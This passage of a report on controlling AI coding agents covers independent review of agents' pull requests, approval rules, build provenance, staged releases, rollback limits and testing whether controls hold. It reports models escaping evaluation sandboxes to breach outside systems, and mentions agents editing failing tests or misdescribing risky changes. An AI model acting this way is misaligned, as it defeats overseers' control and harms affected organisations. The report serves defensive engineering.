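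The findings on review are also weaker than those on output, because He and colleagues had no second company with which to compare the trend in reviews. For output, they could compare developers who had adopted AI with those who had not. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see a smaller surge. Still, its experience fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews slowed across hundreds of firms after agents arrived.

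### How many changes nobody else reviews

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 79 per cent of agents' pull requests to public repositories in the AIDev dataset merged without any outside comment or review. In another collection, MOSAIC-3M, the figure was 49 per cent. A merge without comments or reviews doesn't prove that nobody read the change, and many public projects have only one active developer, so no colleague is available to review changes.

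*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) averages the figures project by project, which stops a few very busy projects from dominating, and compares agents' pull requests with people's:

| Who reviewed the change | Agents' pull requests (%) | People's pull requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1 | 21.5 |
| One other person | 4.6 | 18.7 |
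| Several people | 20.8 | 29.3 |

Agents' changes appear to get almost as much human attention as people's (first row). However, someone other than the person who wrote the change or started the agent reviewed 48 per cent of people's changes and only 25 per cent of agents' (last two rows). Whether agents' changes get less independent review depends on who counts as the author. If the agent does, the person who started it is an independent reviewer, and agents' changes get more independent review than people's. If GitHub is right to treat that person as a co-author, agents' changes get about half as much.

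*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5 per cent of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6 per cent of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that other agents dominate the reviews that agents' changes receive. When people take part, they often give the agent further instructions rather than evaluate its work.

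Developers describe themselves as more cautious than this. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and wanted a clearly accountable person behind each change. They may apply that caution when they review, but many changes never reach a second person.

### The DevOps objection to approval

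Many DevOps practitioners think approval rules do more harm than good. Their best-known evidence comes from Forsgren, Humble and Kim's *Accelerate* (2018), which is based on four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses. The researchers asked teams which approval process they used: approval by an outside body, such as a manager or a change board, for every production change; outside approval for only high-risk production changes; review by colleagues; or no approval process.

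Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared teams' answers about change approval with four measures of performance. Teams that needed outside approval for every change deployed less often, took longer to deliver changes and took longer to restore service after a failure, and they did not report a smaller share of failed changes. Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process, performed better. The researchers concluded that outside approval was worse than no approval at all.

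The survey shows an association, but the cause could run the other way, since a company with fragile systems may set up a board because of its failures. The teams also estimated their own failure rates. A change counted as a failure only if it disrupted the service and needed repair, so a fraudulent change that worked perfectly would not count, although preventing fraud is one of the main purposes of separating duties.

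The finding is still a good reason not to send agents' changes to a distant committee that reads a summary of each one, but it is not a reason to skip a second reader. *Accelerate* recommends that someone who did not write a change review it, either before or immediately after it enters the repository. However, the teams in the survey were reviewing code written by people who could explain it, at a volume people could produce. An agent's explanation may be unreliable, and the company studied by He and colleagues shows what can happen to peer review when the volume triples.

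The usual reply is that review should depend on risk. A spelling correction can merge after automatic checks, while a change to payments needs a person's approval. *Accelerate* found no association between performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes, so it neither supports nor undermines this approach.

Whether it works depends on how well the company can identify the risky changes. Return to the 1,000 changes with 100 flaws, and suppose the company's staff have time to review 300 carefully, missing 30 per cent of the flaws in those. If they skim all 1,000 instead, they miss 70 per cent:

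| How staff spend their time | Flaws in the reviewed changes | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 changes | 100 | 70 |
| Review 300 carefully, chosen well | 60 | 18 + 40 = 58 |
| Review 300 carefully, chosen no better than at random | 30 | 9 + 70 = 79 |

Reviewing only some changes closely is worse than skimming them all if those changes are chosen poorly. If they are chosen well, the benefit is greater than the number of flaws caught suggests, because the missed flaws are mostly in changes that can do less damage. The agent should not choose which changes get close review, since it could describe a risky change as routine, by mistake or to finish its task sooner. Software can instead classify each change by the files, database tables and permissions it affects.

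### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The company reviewed them at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times reported an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, described new safeguards. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), these included requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force.

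Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, with an engineer following inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026) notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that this was Amazon's second public correction of the Financial Times in about three weeks, after the one about the Cost Explorer interruption.

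The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting and reported that the later one omitted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents. CNBC, citing internal documents, reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes both reports alongside Amazon's denial. Treadwell may have proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon never adopted, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. The case is therefore not evidence that such a rule works, or even that Amazon tried one.

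The reported rule would have had practical problems. It would have sent more work to senior engineers, who are usually the hardest to replace. It would also have depended on knowing which changes were AI-assisted. At Bashi AI, about two-thirds of the pull requests that Manji linked to agents had no marker showing that an agent was involved. And if Amazon's account is right, the rule could have missed the one incident that involved AI, because the engineer acted on bad advice and the agent wrote no code. The "controlled friction" that CNBC reported doesn't require knowing whether a change was AI-assisted, because it depends on which part of the site the change affects.

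### The invoice page: who approves it

The fictional shop classifies changes by what they affect. Corrections to help pages can merge after the automatic checks and a model's review. Anything that affects invoices, an existing test or the list of packages also needs approval from a person who did not give the agent its task. The developer who asked for a faster page can comment on the pull request, but her approval doesn't count.

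A model from a different company reviews the change first, in a new session. It receives the task, the code and the test results, but not the agent's conversation. It points out that the page doesn't show that the balance may be out of date, and the agent adds the line "Payments can take a minute to appear".

The human reviewer is Priya, an engineer who looks after payments and owns the edited test. She asks the accountants about the sixty-second delay. They don't mind it on the web page, but the monthly statements use the same code and must always be exact. Nothing in the repository mentions this, so neither model could have found it. The two engineers at Bashi AI similarly told Manji that their reviews mattered when they checked a change against something outside the changed lines.

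The agent makes the statements bypass the stored copies, and Priya approves the edited test. She also reads the code of the three packages, which takes most of a morning, and adds those exact versions to the approved list. She then approves the pull request from her own laptop, where no agent runs. Ten minutes later, the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the new line of text, so her approval lapses and she has to review the change again before it can merge.

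Priya spent her time on the delay and the packages because the agent's questions were about them. The index is one line of code and took less than a second to build on the 10,000 test invoices. The model's review described it as "safe and standard", but neither that review nor Priya's covered how long the index would take to build on 40 million invoices.

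## Releasing in stages and being able to undo

Priya approved text in a repository, but customers will use a program that the pipeline builds from that text, and the two can differ. The build might pick up a newer version of an outside package. Someone with server access might install a program built on a laptop, and an agent with a deployment credential could do the same when a gate blocks its release. The invented shop therefore needs to make sure it releases what Priya approved and to limit the damage if she was wrong to approve it.

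### Matching the program to the approved code

The pipeline builds the program once and uses the same file for the final tests and for production, because a fresh build could contain something that the tests never covered. The build service computes the file's hash and writes its provenance, a record of the file's source, build process and approvals. The service signs this record with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a later alteration. Before a release, the deployment service recomputes the hash, checks the signature and compares the record with its rules. It refuses to deploy a file that has no valid record.

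An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such a record is to fake. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version; forging the record is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the program after the build |
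| 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Changes during the build, except by very capable attackers |

Level 3 matters with agents because the author of a change can influence the commands a build runs. If those commands could read the signing key, an agent could sign its own program.

SLSA's *Source* track covers what happens before the build. At its highest level, two trusted persons must agree to every change, and only humans count as trusted persons. A company may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates package versions, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this definition poorly because a stranger's comment can change what it does even if its code stays the same.

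Google applies similar rules internally, and SLSA grew partly out of them. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the check worked in May 2024 on Borg, the system that runs Google's services. Each service has a policy on which code may run under its identity, and changing the policy requires a review. When someone asks Borg to start a program, Borg checks the program's provenance against the policy before issuing the credentials the program needs to reach other services. The check applies even to people authorised to deploy, so an agent that took over a deployment account still couldn't run a program it had built itself.

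The check covers settings as well as code, because a changed setting can do as much harm. Google also rechecks running programs at least once a day and tells a program's owners if it no longer meets its policy.

In an emergency, a Google engineer can override the check to run unreviewed code. The engineer has to give a reason, and the system saves a copy of the code and alerts both the service's owners and the central security team. This deters misuse by people who expect to answer for it. An agent with a blocked release might use the override, just as some agents edit a failing test to make it pass, so companies should not give agents permission to use it.

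### What provenance doesn't prove

Provenance shows where a program came from and how it was built, but not whether the code is good. Priya could approve a flawed change, and the resulting program would still have a perfect provenance record. A program's SLSA level also doesn't cover the outside packages in it, which have their own levels or none.

A malicious package can have a valid provenance record. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that publishes popular components for websites, within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions had valid SLSA provenance. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

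According to a GitLab advisory, the attackers used a fork of the repository to plant files in a cache that TanStack's own pipeline also used. Their code then took a temporary credential, not a long-lived publishing token, from the build machine's memory and published the packages under TanStack's identity. The provenance correctly identified TanStack's pipeline, but the attackers' code was running inside it.

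Cline's shared cache had created the same kind of vulnerability a few months earlier. It's hard to see how a build service can keep builds from influencing one another, as level 3 requires, if an outsider's build can write to a cache that a release build reads. Grafana Labs was one of the victims of this attack, and afterwards it replaced only some of its credentials.

### Recording which agent wrote a change

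Ordinary provenance doesn't record whether a model wrote the code. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. Only a person may add the line certifying the right to contribute the code, and the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* makes that person fully responsible for the code.

Kernel developers disagree about how much detail is useful. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the agent and version with just "LLM", because the names advertise companies' products and add little information. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, suggested recording what the model did, such as design, code or tests.

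Proposals aimed at companies are more demanding. *Full provenance tracking per change*, a checklist from the consultancy VirtusLab, includes the model version, the prompt's context, the agent's session and the number of attempts. The draft *Predicate Specification* (2026) would attach a signed record to every commit an agent makes, covering the model, the agent's instructions and whether a person approved the result.

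Brauner's objection is reasonable for the kernel, whose maintainers can judge the code regardless of who wrote it. A company has more use for the details. If it learns that someone tampered with an agent's instructions for a week, it needs to find every change the agent made in that time. The number of attempts is also useful, because a change that passed on the twentieth attempt deserves a closer look than one that passed on the first.

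A line in a commit message is easy to omit, and most of the agents' pull requests at Bashi AI had no such line. It would be more reliable for the harness to record the agent and model version and for the code-hosting platform to add the approver, since neither relies on the model for these facts.

### Applying the plan that someone approved

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in configuration files, and a tool makes the real systems match. In the plan step, the tool compares the files with what exists and lists everything it would create, change or destroy. In the apply step, it makes those changes. An agent can write the files and read the plan without holding the credential for the apply step.

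The plan matters because a small edit can have a large effect. Some resources can't be renamed, so changing one word in a file may cause the tool to destroy a database and create an empty one with the new name. A reviewer could easily miss this in the file, but the plan lists the deletion.

The approval protects the company only if the tool applies the plan that was approved. Suppose that on Monday an engineer approves a plan to add one server, and on Tuesday a colleague merges an edit that renames a database. If the pipeline calculates a new plan on Wednesday and applies it under Monday's approval, it destroys the database. The pipeline should instead save the approved plan, check its hash and refuse to apply it if the systems have changed since then. Terraform, a widely used tool, can save a plan and rejects the saved plan if Terraform's own record of the systems has changed, but it can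 miss a change that somebody made by hand outside Terraform.

SLSA has a similar rule for source code. Approval covers only the final version, and approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. By the same logic, approval to apply a plan to the test system shouldn't count for production.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a canary release, the company sends a small share of users to the new version and compares its errors and response times with those of the old version. It increases the share only if the measurements stay normal. If they don't, an automatic rollback returns everyone to the old version, which has to stay ready until the release is complete.

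How much a canary can detect depends on the number of requests. If a site handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version for ten minutes, the new version receives:

1,000 × 600 × 0.01 = 6,000 requests

If 0.1 per cent of requests normally fail, the company expects about 6 errors. A fault that raises the rate to 1 per cent produces about 60, which is far too many to be chance. A fault that raises it to 0.15 per cent produces about 9, but a healthy version would produce 9 or more errors about 15 per cent of the time, so the company can't tell whether the new version is faulty.

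A fault that affects one request in a million is expected to occur 0.006 times in the canary, so it will almost certainly not appear there. The canary would have to run for about three and a half days to have a 95 per cent chance of the fault occurring at least once. After full release, the fault would occur about 86 times a day. That rate may be acceptable if the fault stops a page from loading, but not if it charges a customer twice.

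Faults are harder to detect on small sites. At 10 requests a second, the same canary receives only 60 requests, and even the fault that raises the error rate to 1 per cent would be expected to cause less than one error. The company has to send more users to the new version or wait longer. Some faults don't cause errors on a site of any size. A page that shows a customer somebody else's invoice still loads normally, which is why the shop needed its held-out test.

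An agent that keeps retrying can also spread the harm to more users. If it releases 20 faulty versions, each to a separately chosen random 1 per cent of users, about 18 per cent of users will get at least one of them. Sending every version to the same small group would prevent this, as would limiting the number of attempts.

### Feature flags and untested paths

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. A company can put new code on every server with the flag off, then turn it on for staff, then for 1 per cent of customers and finally for everyone. Turning it off again is usually faster than reinstalling an older version.

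A staged release tests only the code that runs during it. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new check to the system that enforces its cloud customers' quotas, and released it region by region. According to Google's report, as quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty part never ran during the release because only a particular policy change could trigger it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and spread worldwide within seconds, and the programs that read it crashed in every region.

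Google's report said that a feature flag would have let engineers catch the fault in staging. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) asks how Google could know this, since the fault had stayed hidden in production for two weeks. The doubt is justified, because a flag would have helped only if someone had tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was on in just a few places, and Google might have turned it on everywhere by 12 June.

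### Settings that reach every server at once

Companies often release code gradually but apply changes to settings everywhere at once. An outage on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries and screens traffic for other companies' websites, shows the difference. Cloudflare (2025) published its account the same day.

To protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, Cloudflare needed its firewall to examine more of each request. Engineers began raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte through its gradual release system. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The problem didn't harm customers, and nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off.

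The setting that turned off the tool went through a different system, which sent changes to every server within seconds. On servers with an older version of Cloudflare's software, the change triggered a fault that had been in the code for years. The software skipped the tool's rules as intended but then tried to read their results, which didn't exist. Customers accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors on nearly every request.

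Alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident within three minutes. Engineers reversed the change after 24 minutes, and the reversal took about a minute to reach every server. If the setting had gone to a random 1 per cent of servers first, roughly 0.3 per cent of traffic would have failed, and the problem would have been obvious because almost every affected request would have returned an error.

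Cloudflare had a similar, longer outage on 18 November and had already decided to release settings gradually, but hadn't finished the work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that most internal settings now go out in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. In one system, changes reach customers on free plans before paying ones. This reduces commercial damage, but the first stage can miss faults in features that only paying customers use.

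The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that releasing settings in stages is a lot of work and doesn't make much sense for smaller companies, because it slows down development. A small company can still try a setting on one server before the others, which is much less work than building a system like Cloudflare's. It also has to control who can change these settings. An agent that can change a setting on every server at once can bypass the one-server trial, however carefully the company releases its code.

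### What a rollback can't restore

Rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo changes the new one has already made. Another Cloudflare outage, on 20 February 2026, involved both kinds of damage. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their own blocks of internet addresses, so traffic for those addresses goes to Cloudflare. Engineers wrote an automatic task to remove blocks that customers no longer needed, to replace a risky manual process.

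*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task was supposed to request only the blocks marked for deletion, but it left the value in its request empty, so the server returned every block. The task then began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. The rest remained in place because the task worked through the list gradually.

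Cloudflare could reverse the withdrawal of about 800 address blocks in roughly two and a half hours, and some customers restored their own sooner from the dashboard. The other 300 took longer because the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to restore those settings on every server, and they finished five hours after the deletions began.

A plan step might have prevented the outage, since a list of 4,306 deletions would have looked wrong to anyone who expected a handful. Tuber and Trumic describe two planned safeguards. One halts changes that happen too fast or affect too many customers, and the other keeps snapshots of working settings so engineers can restore them quickly. An automatic halt would be particularly useful with agents, which can delete things much faster than a person can respond.

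Some actions need a substitute for rollback before anyone carries them out:

| Action | Why rollback fails | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | The old program can't recreate the records | Hide the data first and delete it days later; keep backups under another account |
| Leaking a secret | Other people may have copied it | Use short-lived secrets; replace a leaked one at once |
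| Sending messages | Recipients may already have read them | Hold messages for a few minutes; require approval for large mailings |
| Publishing a package | Other companies may have installed it | Require approval before publication; withdraw a bad version and warn users |
| Changing the database schema | The old program may not work with the new structure | Add the new structure first; remove the old one in a later release |

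A database's schema is its structure of tables and columns. To replace a column, the shop can add the new one, copy the data across and have the program write to both for a while. The old program still works during this period. The shop deletes the old column only when it is sure it won't need to go back to the old program.

Delayed deletion works only if the agent can't shorten the delay, and backups need similar protection. A backup in an account the agent can't reach would survive a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but the company also has to practise restoring it.

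Removing something from public view doesn't undo its publication. SLSA warns that content removed from a repository may survive in backups and on developers' machines, and recommends that an administrator and at least one other trusted person approve any such removal. Deleting malicious packages from npm also doesn't replace the credentials of people who used them. After the TanStack attack, those users had to replace their passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and other systems, according to a summary in traeai's *Postmortem*.

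The distinction also helps a company decide where to use its reviewers' time. A canary can replace some of the review when a mistake would be easy to notice and reverse, but someone should approve other actions in advance. Software, not the agent, should make this distinction, as it should when choosing changes for close review. It can use the requested operation to identify most of the actions that need approval.

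### The invoice page: releasing the index

At the invented shop, Priya's approval lets the pull request merge. The build service builds the program once and signs its provenance, which lists the source version and the exact versions of the three packages. The harness adds the agent's account and model version, and the repository platform adds the names of Priya and the developer who gave the agent its task.

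The program is easy to undo, so the shop releases it first, with a feature flag keeping the stored copies of invoices off. The site handles 1,000 requests a second, but only five of them are for the invoice page. A 1 per cent canary would serve only 30 invoice pages in ten minutes, so the shop runs the canary at 10 per cent for two hours, which gives 3,600 pages. It expects about 4 errors if nothing is wrong and 36 if the error rate has risen to 1 per cent. It sees 5 and completes the release.

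A canary release can't limit the index's effects to a few customers, because all customers share one database. The plan lists one operation, "create index on invoices", and the table's size, 40 million rows. The shop requires a rehearsal for any structural change to a table that large, so a database engineer restores last night's backup under a separate account and builds the index there. The agent can't access this copy because it contains real customers' records.

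The index takes seven minutes to build, and the shop's database, PostgreSQL, by default blocks changes to a table while it builds an index. During that time, no customer could have placed an order that needed an invoice. The shop could have removed the index afterwards, but that would not have brought back customers who had bought elsewhere.

PostgreSQL can also build an index while allowing changes to the table, though this takes longer and can leave an unusable index behind if it fails. The agent opens a small pull request to use this method. The pipeline produces a new plan, which Priya approves because the old approval doesn't cover it. In a second rehearsal, the build takes 19 minutes and a stream of test orders goes through without delay. The deployment service checks that the plan is the one Priya approved and applies it early on a Tuesday, when few people are shopping.

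By breakfast, the invoice page loads in 0.6 seconds instead of nine. The developer turns on the stored copies for staff, and the time drops to 0.4 seconds. She and Priya agree that saving another 0.2 seconds isn't worth a sixty-second delay and three packages that somebody has to keep checking. They leave the flag off for customers, and the agent's next task is to remove the packages and restore the original test.

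## Testing whether the controls hold

The hypothetical shop has a faster invoice page and no unhappy customers, but one good outcome is weak evidence that its controls work. The firewall never had to block a forbidden connection, and the deployment service never had to refuse a request from the agent. Testing these controls requires deliberately attempting actions they should block.

### A test for each control

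| Control | Test | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials | Use the agent's account to push to the main version and to read the production database | Both systems refuse |
| Policy engine | Ask to delete data from a dummy database labelled as production, and from one with no label | The engine denies both requests |
| Link between the policy engine and the deployment service | Switch the engine off and send a request it normally allows | Nothing happens until the engine is running again |
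| Automatic checks and reviewers | Open a pull request that contains a planted fault | A check or a reviewer stops it before the merge |
| Backups | Restore last night's copy to an empty machine | The records open and none are missing |
| Logs | Compare a day's log with the records of the systems the agent used | Every action appears in both |

The tester needs dummy targets because a broken control will let forbidden requests through. The tester also needs to pair each forbidden request with an allowed one. Otherwise, if someone has mistyped the service's address and every request fails, the tester will think the policy blocked them. The tester should also try several ways of performing each forbidden action, since a rule that blocks the delete tool may not block a script that does the same thing.

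Switching off the policy engine shows whether the enforcement point fails closed, refusing every request, or fails open, letting requests through. If it fails open, an ordinary crash of the engine stops the policy from being enforced. If it fails closed, an outage blocks every deployment, including one that would repair the engine, so the organization needs an emergency route that only people can use. Enforcement points may also cache a recent "allow" to save time, so the tester should withdraw a permission and measure how long the agent can still use it.

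For the planted change, the shop can reintroduce a fault that once reached its customers, which is more realistic than an invented one. A separate block has to keep the change out of production in case everyone misses it. Reviewers should know that planted faults exist but not which pull requests contain them. If they catch 14 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70 per cent, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 88 per cent.

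Whoever tests the backups should do a practice restore without the original disk, because PocketOS lost access to its recent backups along with the disk. The tester should record how long the restore took and how old the newest recovered record is.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester sends a control 100 forbidden requests and it refuses them all. If the control's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

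(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

If agents make 1,000 requests a year that a control should block, a 3 per cent failure rate would let about 30 through. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 100 trials raises the limit from 3 to about 4.7 per cent.

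The number of trials in a test depends on the control. Cedar is deterministic, so sending it the same request 100 times counts as one trial. The tester learns more from 100 different requests, some with missing labels or misspelt names. A classifier can give different answers to the same request, so repeating it is informative, but only about that kind of request. The 3 per cent limit also doesn't apply to an attacker, who will look for the request most likely to succeed instead of picking one at random.

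A clean result can also go out of date. A new model may take actions the old one never took, and a new tool may open a route that nobody tested. The shop can run the quick tests automatically whenever its policies, tools or models change, and schedule the restore and the planted faults a few times a year.

### Measures worth keeping

Tests use made-up requests, so the shop also needs figures from ordinary work. Every figure in this table can be zero, or missing, for a bad reason:

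| Measure | What it helps to judge | What a zero or a blank may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Whether agents attempt forbidden actions | Requests that bypass the control |
| False refusals | How much legitimate work the control blocks | Staff who no longer bother to report them |
| Faults caught before merging | Whether the checks and reviewers find anything | Checks that can't fail |
| Faults found after merging | What the checks and reviewers miss | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
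| Time to restore | How long customers would wait | A restore that nobody has tried |

The simplest safeguard is to record how many requests the control examined. If it examined 40,000 and refused none, the agents may have stayed within their limits, but if it examined none, someone has disconnected it or the agents have another way to do the work. Planting a forbidden request every week tests whether the control can still refuse.

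Even a low rate of false refusals can make most refusals wrong, because forbidden requests are usually rare. Suppose agents make 10,000 requests a month, of which 10 are forbidden. A control that refuses 9 of those 10, along with 1 per cent of the legitimate requests, produces about 109 refusals, only 8 per cent of them correct. Staff who review these refusals will come to expect false alarms.

A team can estimate what share of faults its checks catch by counting the faults found before and after merging. If the checks caught 45 faults last quarter and customers reported another 5, the checks stopped 90 per cent of the known faults. Neither count includes undiscovered faults, so the percentage can rise simply because customers reported fewer. Testing with deliberately planted faults avoids this problem because the tester knows how many there were.

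### What field studies can tell a company

A single company has too few serious failures to learn much from its own record. Larger studies have more data, but they measure the use of AI and don't separate the effect of controls from other factors.

For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) used nearly 5,000 survey responses from technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability.

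The throughput result differed from the one in DORA's 2024 report. In that report, each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 1.5 per cent decrease in throughput and a 7.2 per cent decrease in stability, according to *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a compilation by the software vendor Encore. Harvey told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed recovered first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

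These are associations in survey answers. A company in a hurry may both adopt AI early and release carelessly, which would make AI look like the cause of the instability. The amplifier idea fits the view that good controls protect a company, but companies with good controls probably also have experienced staff and tidy code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub data with Microsoft's internal usage records for more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The earlier date matters because many of today's apparent non-users have AI tools that don't show up in the data.

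Developers who had adopted AI autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) than they would have without AI. They also worked on 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases. New apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. Because this is below 1, more of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, if a single stage of production weights code and human effort equally and human effort stays constant, 180 per cent more code raises output by about 24 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

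A company can't tell from this gap whether its gates work well, because reviewers may have stopped bad code or merely delayed good code. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

Data from CircleCI, which sells a pipeline service and so has a commercial interest in the subject, also support this. The company analysed more than 28 million pipeline runs. Average throughput rose by 59 per cent in a year, but most of the gain went to the top 5 per cent of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*.

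None of these studies isolates the effect of a control. A company with many repositories could measure this by enforcing a new gate in a random half of them and running it in log-only mode in the rest. After six months, it could compare the two halves on faults found after merging and on how long changes waited.

### Isolation that nobody had tested enough

In July 2026, two AI laboratories learned that they had trusted a control too much. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models bypassed limits meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations'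 systems during evaluations that Anthropic believed had no internet connection.

The failures call for different tests. Anthropic and an outside partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the internet connection was open. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations would have helped. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the sealed environment in which its models ran, but the models found unknown flaws. A routine connection check would have missed those flaws, so OpenAI needed another control behind the sandbox.

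OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these evaluations. An internal team had already observed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The monitoring tool would have passed a test that ended when the alert appeared, so testers have to keep timing until the agent stops.

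Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A random 10 per cent sample would have missed all six runs about half the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

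Both companies have since added safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says a classifier now monitors for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. Prompts should now include an instruction not to use the internet, instead of a claim that no internet access is available.

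OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

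OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the records from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Replaying a real failure is a good test, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors, which made the test easier than it looks.

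On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Isolation had failed again, but this time monitoring detected the failure. Eighteen minutes is quick for people but too slow to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS, so monitoring can't replace a control that blocks the action.

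In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found further weaknesses, including in virtual machines that OpenAI had already hardened.

### Records the agent can't change

Anthropic could review 141,006 runs because it had kept the transcripts. Outside investigators depend on such records even more. When METR (2026) examined the July incident with Redwood Research, OpenAI first gave it an incomplete set of transcripts, and METR pointed out the limitations. OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August, which METR believes greatly strengthened its report.

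An agent that can write to its own log can accidentally damage it, for example by running a script that clears old files from a full disk, and could also hide something on purpose. The shop's systems therefore immediately send their records to a separate account, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent edit or delete old ones. OpenAI recommends similar write-once storage for transcripts of its own agents, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

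A company can also make tampering visible by including the previous entry's hash in each log entry. If someone alters or removes an entry, the later hashes no longer match. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, though, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

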